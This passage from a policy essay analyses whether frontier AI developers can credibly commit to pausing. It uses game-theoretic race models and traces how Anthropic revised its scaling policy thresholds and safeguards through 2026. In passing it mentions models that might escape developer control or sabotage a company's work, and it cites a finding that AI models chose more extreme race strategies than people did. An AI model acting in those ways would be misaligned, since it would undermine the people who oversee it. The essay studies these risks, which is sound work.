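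Even news about who has stopped can have mixed effects. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can't restart once they stop, each suspecting that its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may either stop together at once or race forever, and if it is high, they almost always stop. Faster news makes it safer to go first, since a sensible rival will follow sooner. But a company also loses less by waiting for its rival to go first, so a plan to stop on the same day can fail. In one numerical example, the companies put the odds that a rival is sensible at about 1 to 11. As detection speeds up, they first lose the ability to stop together, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is about four times faster still. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would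 help.

### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players, but the Future of Life Institute grades nine developers. Suppose that in an assurance game like the one at H = 40, one developer's refusal makes pausing as unattractive to the rest as if everyone had refused. If rivals decide independently, pausing is worthwhile for a developer with four rivals only if it thinks each is at least 84 percent likely to pause. With eight rivals, the threshold is 92 percent. In practice, developers' decisions would probably not be independent. A frightening accident might persuade them all at once, so a joint pause may be easier just after one.

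Punishment is also harder to target in a group. If one developer out of five cheats and the other four start racing in response, the four also punish one another. They might prefer to overlook the cheating, and a developer that expects this has less reason to keep its word.

In most of the formal results, more competitors mean more danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

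*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more companies shifts the industry towards speed. Above a critical market size, companies race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them, much as both developers in the example race at H = 40 and get −3. The paper finds that mergers and commitment devices can help in some circumstances. Mergers would make a joint pause easier to arrange, but would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

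*Racing to Ruin* makes the more hopeful argument that, in theory, any number of companies could all come to stop. This requires that the danger is high enough, that all the companies are known to be rational, and that each can see at once when another stops. Each company that stops then knows that the rest will follow one by one, until the last one left also prefers to stop. The argument fails if the companies can't observe each other perfectly, or if even one refuses to stop.

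### What the models leave out

Real people don't play these games as the theory assumes. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, though unsafe choices always score more in the round itself. In the experiment, falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, the developer in second or third place is the greatest risk to a pause. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and found that leading AI models adopted more extreme strategies than people did, so companies that take strategic advice from their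 own models might be steered toward more extreme strategies.

Nearly all the models treat a company as a single decision-maker, although founders, directors, employees and investors may each see a different game. Most also allow only a choice between stopping and continuing. A real developer can delay pretraining while it continues to use its best model internally, and its rivals then have to decide whether that counts as pausing. Except for *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the safe level rises steadily, the models largely leave out what a pause is for. If the developers in the example used the time to halve the danger, the value of a later pause would also change. Their assurance game might even turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a safer race is more tempting to join.

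The largest gap is the value of H. A company's own losses, like its shareholders', can't exceed what it is worth. A company that earns 5 in every period, with a discount factor of 0.8, is worth 25, just below the 27 at which the prisoner's dilemma ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 50 and would be in an assurance game. On purely financial grounds, then, a company that expects a long and profitable future has more reason to join a pause than one that is betting everything on the next two years. A company earning 5 per period would reach the 80 needed for pausing alone only if its discount factor were about 0.94 or higher, or if its leaders also counted harm to people outside it.

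## Does a careful developer's pause only hand the lead to rivals?

A careful developer that pauses nearly always loses some of its lead. But this makes the world more dangerous only if the developer is much safer than whoever overtakes it, and if its rivals carry on roughly as they would have anyway. The replaceability argument is that both conditions usually hold, so when a careful company stops, a careless one takes its place and the total risk does not fall. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, mainly because of this argument.

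### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its best model was then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed the security it needed before training or storing a level 3 model, and the further protections it needed before anyone could use one.

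Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. When it announced this policy, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

Anthropic's procedure was to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It designed the tests to raise the alarm before a model was dangerous. If the alarm went off and the security for the next level was not ready, the company would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also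 promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In the same document, Anthropic rejected the replaceability argument. It would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' advanced AI, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own dangerous model acceptable. It warned that reasoning otherwise could lead to a "race to the bottom". It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

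The first page of Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But by then the exception, once limited to emergencies, covered careless rivals in general. In the May 2025 version, the company reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger if rivals were already being careless. If it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate.

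### What it promises now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 (2026), it blamed a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but nobody can achieve much alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful work on safety. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

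The old exception already covered a careless rival that was about to pass a threshold, so the rewrite matters most when Anthropic reaches the threshold first. In his April 2026 commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the company is now willing to reach dangerous levels of ability before anyone else, even where the danger it adds is not small.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a review of how the policy had worked. Its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models arrived before the trial ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, some safeguards that later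 levels seemed to require, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

These problems are real, but they mostly concern how Anthropic had worded its promise. An ambiguous test is a reason to choose a better trigger. Only the collective action problem bears on whether a pause would help once the danger was clear.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer promises to do alone. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. If AI could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic thinks the industry should have security that would keep even the most powerful states from stealing model weights. Its own plans include research projects on how to achieve such security.

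An appendix to version 3.0 sets out how the company will respond to its competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which the company defined in that version as models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
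| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
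| Anything else | No delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix, but it probably describes the usual state of the industry. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei thinks, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. It will also struggle to find strong evidence that all its close competitors are safe, because it knows so little about their unreleased models. In both cases, uncertainty favours continuing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

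Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if others were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. In theory, both policies could lead to the same standard, but a company that has to justify lowering its standard will behave differently from one that only has to raise it once certain conditions are proven.

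Readers complained that the rewrite was unclear about whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, went slightly further, saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This is reassuring about the company's attitude, and the delay it announced in November is consistent with it. But every company is free to pause, so saying so does not give outsiders a commitment they can hold Anthropic to.

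### The defence and the mast

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. According to Futurism, he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He denied that Anthropic had made a U-turn, and said it was committed to doing as well as its competitors or better on catastrophic risk if all of them were openly doing the right thing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

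Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, earlier wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. He now argues that companies know too little to choose binding conditions well, so they may commit to a halt that nobody thinks wise when the time comes. He regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a promise to pause unilaterally. In his view, its main purposes were to make the company build safeguards in time and to give regulators something to copy. He still thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and Mowshowitz reports that he has written these down in a private document. The document may help Anthropic think clearly, but outsiders cannot rely on conditions they have not seen.

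Many people had understood the policy differently. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. (In Greek myth, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.) When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

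Hubinger's explanation fits his words, but I doubt many readers at the time would have drawn that distinction.

 

Drake Thomas, another employee, was more candid. He thinks the new policy is better but conceded that much of the original text, and much of what staff said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far firmer than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach as far back as January 2025. People outside the company could have kept relying on the old policy for another year.

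Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of Anthropic's change to its pause promise, argued that the company and its staff had used the promise to recruit people who worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the promise had played some part in recruitment, but said the aim had been to get such commitments into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is even partly right, this is an example of time inconsistency, because the company benefited from other people's trust before it had to decide whether to pause.

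Habryka and Mowshowitz think that Anthropic was right to drop a promise it was not going to keep, but that it should still be held accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz concludes that the company now has only statements of intent, and objects to its continued use of the word "committed". He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost, though a six-week pause probably wouldn't be long enough to qualify.

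Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception for rivals, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little danger even when they added a lot. They prefer the open withdrawal, though they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Their preference depends on pausing being a bad option, which the replaceability argument is supposed to show.

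### The argument in numbers

Suppose one company will be the first to build a very powerful AI, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on how careful that company is. A careful firm has a 40 percent chance of being first, and its AI would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Its careless rivals have a combined 60 percent chance, and their AI would carry a 15 percent risk. The total risk is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15, or 11 percent. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows how a pause might change the total risk.

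| What happens | Careful firm's chance of being first | Careful firm's risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 40% | 5% | 15% | 11.0% |
| The careful firm pauses and gains nothing from it | 25% | 5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| The pause halves the firm's own risk | 25% | 2.5% | 15% | 11.9% |
| The rivals also become somewhat safer | 25% | 2.5% | 13% | 10.4% |
| The firm doesn't pause, but cuts corners to keep up | 40% | 10% | 15% | 13.0% |

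The second and third rows illustrate Anthropic's argument, which is a serious one. Even if the pause made the careful firm's AI perfectly safe, the total risk would be 11.25 percent, slightly higher than if the firm had never paused. But in the fourth row, a small improvement by the rivals is enough to reverse the result, because they are now likely to win. If the pause halves the firm's own risk, it breaks even when the rivals cut theirs only from 15 percent to about 13.8 percent.

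More generally, let *p* be the careful firm's chance of being first, *c* its risk and *r* its rivals' risk, and mark the values after a pause with a prime. The pause lowers total risk if

*p*′(*c* − *c*′) + (1 − *p*′)(*r* − *r*′) > (*p* − *p*′)(*r* − *c*).

The left side is what the world gains from a safer firm and safer rivals. The right side is what the world loses when a rival takes the lead. That loss depends on the gap between *r* and *c*, so losing the lead does no harm if the careful firm is no safer than its rivals.

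This matters a great deal for a conditional pause commitment, which applies only when a company's safeguards have fallen behind its model. A firm that is usually careful may not be very safe at that moment. Suppose its risk is 12 percent until it fixes the problem, and a pause would halve that risk. The total risk is then 13.8 percent if it continues and 12.75 percent if it pauses, even though it loses just as much of its lead and its rivals do nothing differently. Anthropic compares responsible developers with irresponsible ones, but the old promise covered what a responsible developer should do when it could not act responsibly at full speed. It might still be safer than its rivals then, though by less than its reputation suggests.

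The last row of the table shows the danger of staying in the race, where a firm may have to behave more like its rivals to keep up. If that raises its own risk above 8.75 percent, even the useless pause in the second row would have been better for the world.

The example also assumes that only the first powerful AI matters. If the rivals finish a few months later with an equally dangerous AI, the careful firm prevents nothing by finishing first unless it uses those months to protect everyone else. If both AIs get built and each could independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 19.25 percent without a pause and about 17.1 percent with a pause that halves the careful firm's risk, whoever finishes first. Kaplan argued in Anthropic's defence that it would add no risk by continuing when others were going ahead. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, but much less so for a model that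 might escape its developer's control.

### How long a pause, and what the firm could do with it

In the original example, the firm starts with a 40 percent chance of being first, and a pause that halves its risk is worthwhile as long as that chance stays above 32 percent. The firm can therefore lose 8 points, but not 15. A pause of a few weeks might lower its chance by the smaller amount, and a year's pause would probably lower it by far more.

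Anthropic's old promise would have required the company to stay paused until its safeguards were ready, however long that took, and Karnofsky feared that the highest levels of security could take years. The replaceability argument is strong against such an open-ended promise, but much weaker against a promise to stop for, say, up to two months, which Anthropic could have made instead. The appendix no longer requires even a short delay in the usual situation, where rivals are close behind and not demonstrably safe.

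Anthropic's claim that a paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research also depends on how long the pause lasts. In 2023 Anthropic argued almost the opposite, that during a pause it could use its best models from the previous safety level to develop protections for the next. Researchers can learn a lot from a model slightly behind the frontier, and work on security or filters may not need a better one. But new kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in more capable models, and a company two generations behind could not study them. Others might also take its advice less seriously. Kaplan worried that Anthropic would "lose relevance" if it stopped while others went ahead.

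### What rivals and governments might do

The rivals' response affects the result in the example most, and it is the hardest part to predict. Anthropic originally hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. It has some evidence that this happened. In its 2026 review, the company noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies had added filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

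But rivals copied measures that did little harm to their business. Publishing a framework does not slow a company down, and a filter against weapons advice puts off few customers. Anthropic has never paused for long, so rivals have not had the chance to copy a long pause. It would be optimistic to assume they would copy one as they copied a policy document. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity.

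Rivals can also imitate a developer that weakens its promises. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's reversal as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return. Two months later, Meta removed its sentence about stopping development. There is no evidence that it did so because of Anthropic, but it was easier to do after the company with the strongest reputation for safety had gone first.

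A pause might also affect rivals indirectly, by alarming governments. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously, and could have prompted efforts to solve the collective action problem. They doubt that a published report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead. Chris Painter of METR had a related worry that, without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

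Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a company that stopped alone would mostly look deluded. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a slowdown, so a company that wants one should try to stay in front. This argument has some merit, since a company in last place gets little attention when it asks everyone to slow down. But if the leader never pauses, its rivals have only its word to go on, and they have heard such proposals before. The effect of a pause would also depend heavily on the evidence behind it, and a frightening incident might persuade many more people than an ambiguous biology test would.

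Anthropic can also influence the political climate it cites as a reason. Williams and Freund point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should push hard for regulation, and its efforts in early 2026 fell short of that. Amodei's proposals in November went further, although he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### China

Chinese developers, whom American law can't restrain, make the argument sound more urgent, but they matter much more for long pauses than for short ones. If American developers usually lead by six to twelve months, which Amodei estimates is the most they can expect, a six-week pause by one of them would not put a Chinese company in front. Another American company would take the lead, and a law could make that company stop too. A pause of a year, or a long halt by every American developer at once, would require either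 Chinese cooperation or a willingness to give up the lead.

Continuing development can also hand rivals the lead. A state that stole the weights of an American company's best model would catch up with that company at once. Anthropic's old policy made security against theft one of the main conditions for continuing to train. Mowshowitz understands Karnofsky to say that the company should not slow down merely because it cannot prevent such a theft, even with a model that could greatly speed up AI research. That position should trouble anyone whose main fear is a Chinese lead, because a pause of a few months to secure the weights could protect more of the American lead than it used up.

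### Every company can say the same

Suppose three companies each believe their own AI would carry a 5 percent risk and each of the other two would carry 15 percent. Each company does the calculation in the first rows of the table and decides not to pause. They can't all be right, and if the true figure is 10 percent for each, the risk is the same whoever comes first. Any pause that makes one company's AI safer then lowers the overall risk. If all three paused and halved their risk, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent.

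Companies have reasons to overrate how careful they are compared with their rivals. Each sees its own staff's safety work but little of what its rivals do, and believing that it is the careful one lets it do what it already wants to do. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that a company that has decided the race is better with it involved can never decide to stop racing. Anthropic's November delay shows that "never" is too strong, but the delay was short enough for the company to stay in the race.

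One company's use of its exception can also let the other use its own. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards, Anthropic could no longer show that all its competitors were safe, so it would have no duty to match them. If Anthropic then went ahead with a dangerous model and weak protections, OpenAI could use its own exception for careless rivals. OpenAI would still have to be somewhat more protective than Anthropic, which limits the damage, but neither company would have to be as careful as it once promised.

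Anthropic must at least explain itself when it uses the argument. If it believes the risk from the industry's models is high and goes ahead partly because of what others are doing, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain what the world gains from its continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument, and since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for an outside review. The reviewer could usefully ask for the numbers in the example above: how likely the company thinks its own model is to cause a catastrophe, how much worse it thinks its rivals are, and how many weeks it could stop before the difference mattered.

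## How can a developer avoid a pause without openly breaking its word?

Instead of withdrawing its promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, a developer can leave the promise in place and avoid the pause by reinterpreting or rewriting its terms. This is soft defection. The people who do this may be sincere, and outsiders may struggle to tell soft defection from an honest correction.

A developer can do this in at least five ways:

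- raise or redefine the threshold
- change the test
- judge that the model has not quite crossed
- lower the safeguard that crossing requires
- turn the requirement into a goal

Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, partly because it has revised its policy so often and partly because it publishes its reasons.

### Moving thresholds and changing tests

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its original threshold for models that can copy themselves into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require level 3 protections. The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for models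 that could significantly advance AI development.

Anthropic also loosened its testing rules that month. The new policy allowed six months between tests instead of three, and replaced a fixed safety margin with informal estimates. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not fully kept the old rules. Its latest tests were three days late, some did not use basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and the tests in one area were not designed around the promised margin.

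Anthropic relaxed two rules that it had found hard to keep. Three days is trivial, and the company had a fair reason for the longer interval, since frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. But a model can improve a great deal in six months.

In March 2025 the developer dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise is more flexible, but it does not ensure that a test exists before anyone needs it.

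OpenAI's December 2023 framework included persuasion among the dangers it tracked, but the company dropped that category in the April 2025 version because it decided to handle persuasion through other policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies were looking at much the same technology, so their disagreement supports the view that these lists of dangers are still partly guesswork.

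A single revision can also loosen a threshold in one way and tighten it in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set its higher biological and chemical weapons threshold at models that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since May 2026 a model must instead be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, which is probably harder. But the threshold now also covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, whereas before it covered only those that could do far more.

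### Lowering the safeguard

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which defines which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended this exclusion to every insider compromised by a state and every sophisticated insider acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections.

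Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the main danger at level 3 was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the filters) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it in the week before a launch that depended on this standard. If the company could not have met the earlier wording, the amendment let it avoid a delay.

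For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer be able to stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from causing catastrophic harm.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have less need to amend their standards, because their frameworks already let them accept weaker safeguards in light of what rivals do. A company that uses such a clause follows its framework without changing it, so outsiders have no new text to compare with the old one.

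### Judging that a model has not quite crossed

From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

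On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. But since October 2024 its policy had required it to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under such a rule, growing difficulty in ruling out a threshold should count as a reason to treat it as crossed.

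To its credit, Anthropic supplemented its judgement with a published report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The report covered some of the same points as an affirmative case would, so the ruling may have reduced safety only a little. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

Anthropic also published a broader risk report that month. In May, METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the questions were coarse. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

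### The AI research threshold in 2026

The threshold that replaced it concerned the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic reworded it twice within five months.

| Version | When AI-driven acceleration crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could fit two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Overall abilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and this could lead to even greater acceleration |
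| 3.4, July 2026 | Abilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI helped much. Further acceleration seems likely |

Since April, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

The February wording could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In the April version, Anthropic specified the rate of progress, which is much harder to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers' work is only one source of progress, alongside the computing power for training and experiments, and that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. She estimates, very roughly, that AI would have to speed up researchers about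 tenfold to double overall progress. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier.

The July version raised the threshold again. Suppose a company's models gained at most 10 points a year on some scale before AI helped much. Improvements have since become harder to find, so the models would now gain only 7 points a year without AI, but with it they gain 15. The company would have met the April test for speed, because 15 is more than twice 7, but it would fail the July test, because 15 is only one and a half times 10. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which AI may not cause if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic drew it when it was already close to the threshold.

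The change took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July and listed the new wording among the changes since the previous report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

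METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the models might already have crossed the threshold.

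On the same day, METR published a wider assessment, for which Anthropic had provided internal data and interviews between August and October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks gave a main estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI by October, also with much uncertainty.

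Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

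Anthropic's position shifted within days. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, expected progress counts as well as observed progress.

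This counts against the view that Anthropic will always find a reason to say it is below a threshold. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence. It may have been encouraged to be frank because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering. It also had little to lose by being frank, because by then crossing the threshold required it to do very little.

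### What crossing required

Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold creates one firm new duty. If Anthropic redacts a risk report covering such a model so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the full text and comment publicly. Anthropic must delay development only in the two situations described in its appendix on competitors.

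The rest is a list of plans. For example, Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and check its models systematically for harmful tendencies. Some of these plans belong to its safety roadmap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the roadmap's contents "are not hard commitments but rather public goals". A company that misses such a goal has to explain itself in its next report, but it doesn't have to stop training, as it would if it had missed a requirement for further training.

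Setting goals can still lead a developer to do the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters, almost three months before its target date. But Anthropic had been moderately confident of reaching this goal. Security against the most capable states is much harder, and Anthropic has promised only research on it.

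Version 2.2, in force until February 2026, would have required far more. Its higher AI research threshold was also a dramatic acceleration of progress, defined somewhat differently. A model that crossed it needed at least level 4 security, meant to protect the weights from state-level attackers. Such a model would almost certainly have crossed the lower threshold too, so Anthropic would also have had to make an affirmative case. Anthropic doubted that one company could achieve the strongest security alone, so in November 2026 it would probably have had to pause or invoke its exception for careless rivals.

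### Telling learning from evasion

The companies have a good case for revising their policies. They wrote the first thresholds before anyone had built the models they covered, and some were bound to be wrong. A halt over a harmless model would waste money and make people take the next alarm less seriously. Anthropic also publishes a changelog that lets critics see exactly what it altered, which a company intent on evasion would be unlikely to do.

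Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts part of this, arguing that if developers could never relax a rule, they would never write a strict one. But he expects them to change or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and he wants it to be much harder to change a rule, especially when a launch is pending. He thinks a developer should sometimes follow a rule it has come to think foolish, even at a real disadvantage to itself, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to change the rules. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not.

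The direction of a developer's revisions is one sign of whether they are honest corrections or ways to avoid a pause. If the early thresholds were honest guesses, about as likely to be too lax as too strict, later corrections should go both ways. Anthropic's do to some extent, because it has added thresholds as well as loosening them. It also deliberately made its first tests overcautious, so some loosening was to be expected. However, the additions mostly covered abilities that models did not yet have, so they did not constrain the company at the time, while some of the loosening affected rules that were about to apply. A developer could make its revisions more credible by tightening a rule that was about to delay its own model.

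Developers release models so often that almost any rule revision will fall close to a launch, so timing is informative only if the revised rule governs the model about to launch. The insider amendment of May 2025 looks bad because it changed the standard that Opus 4 required. The July 2026 change raises similar doubts because it came a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models against the threshold. The period after the November announcement does not raise such doubts. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so it had not rewritten the threshold in the three weeks after declaring that it had met it.

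Anthropic's practice is weakest on advance notice. Its policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, so critics can object only after the change is made. OpenAI did better in August 2026, when it announced that it would revise its framework and then rated Astra Critical under the old definition.

The best evidence is probably the agreement of an outsider who has seen the data and does not depend on the company. METR's judgement carries extra weight because its team had not expected to find much acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR published its doubts about the July models in November, more than a month after Anthropic had assessed a newer model, Opus 5.5. An outside opinion can prevent soft defection only if it arrives before the developer acts on its own reading of the rule.

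## When have developers held back a finished model?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back finished models for months. As far as outsiders can tell, no safety framework required them to. Managers chose to wait, usually when their company was ahead of its rivals. These delays are good evidence that a developer can restrain itself under competition, but weaker evidence that it would keep a promise it had come to regret.

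| Model | Period of the hold | Stated reason | What ended the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI saw little misuse, and others had built similar models |
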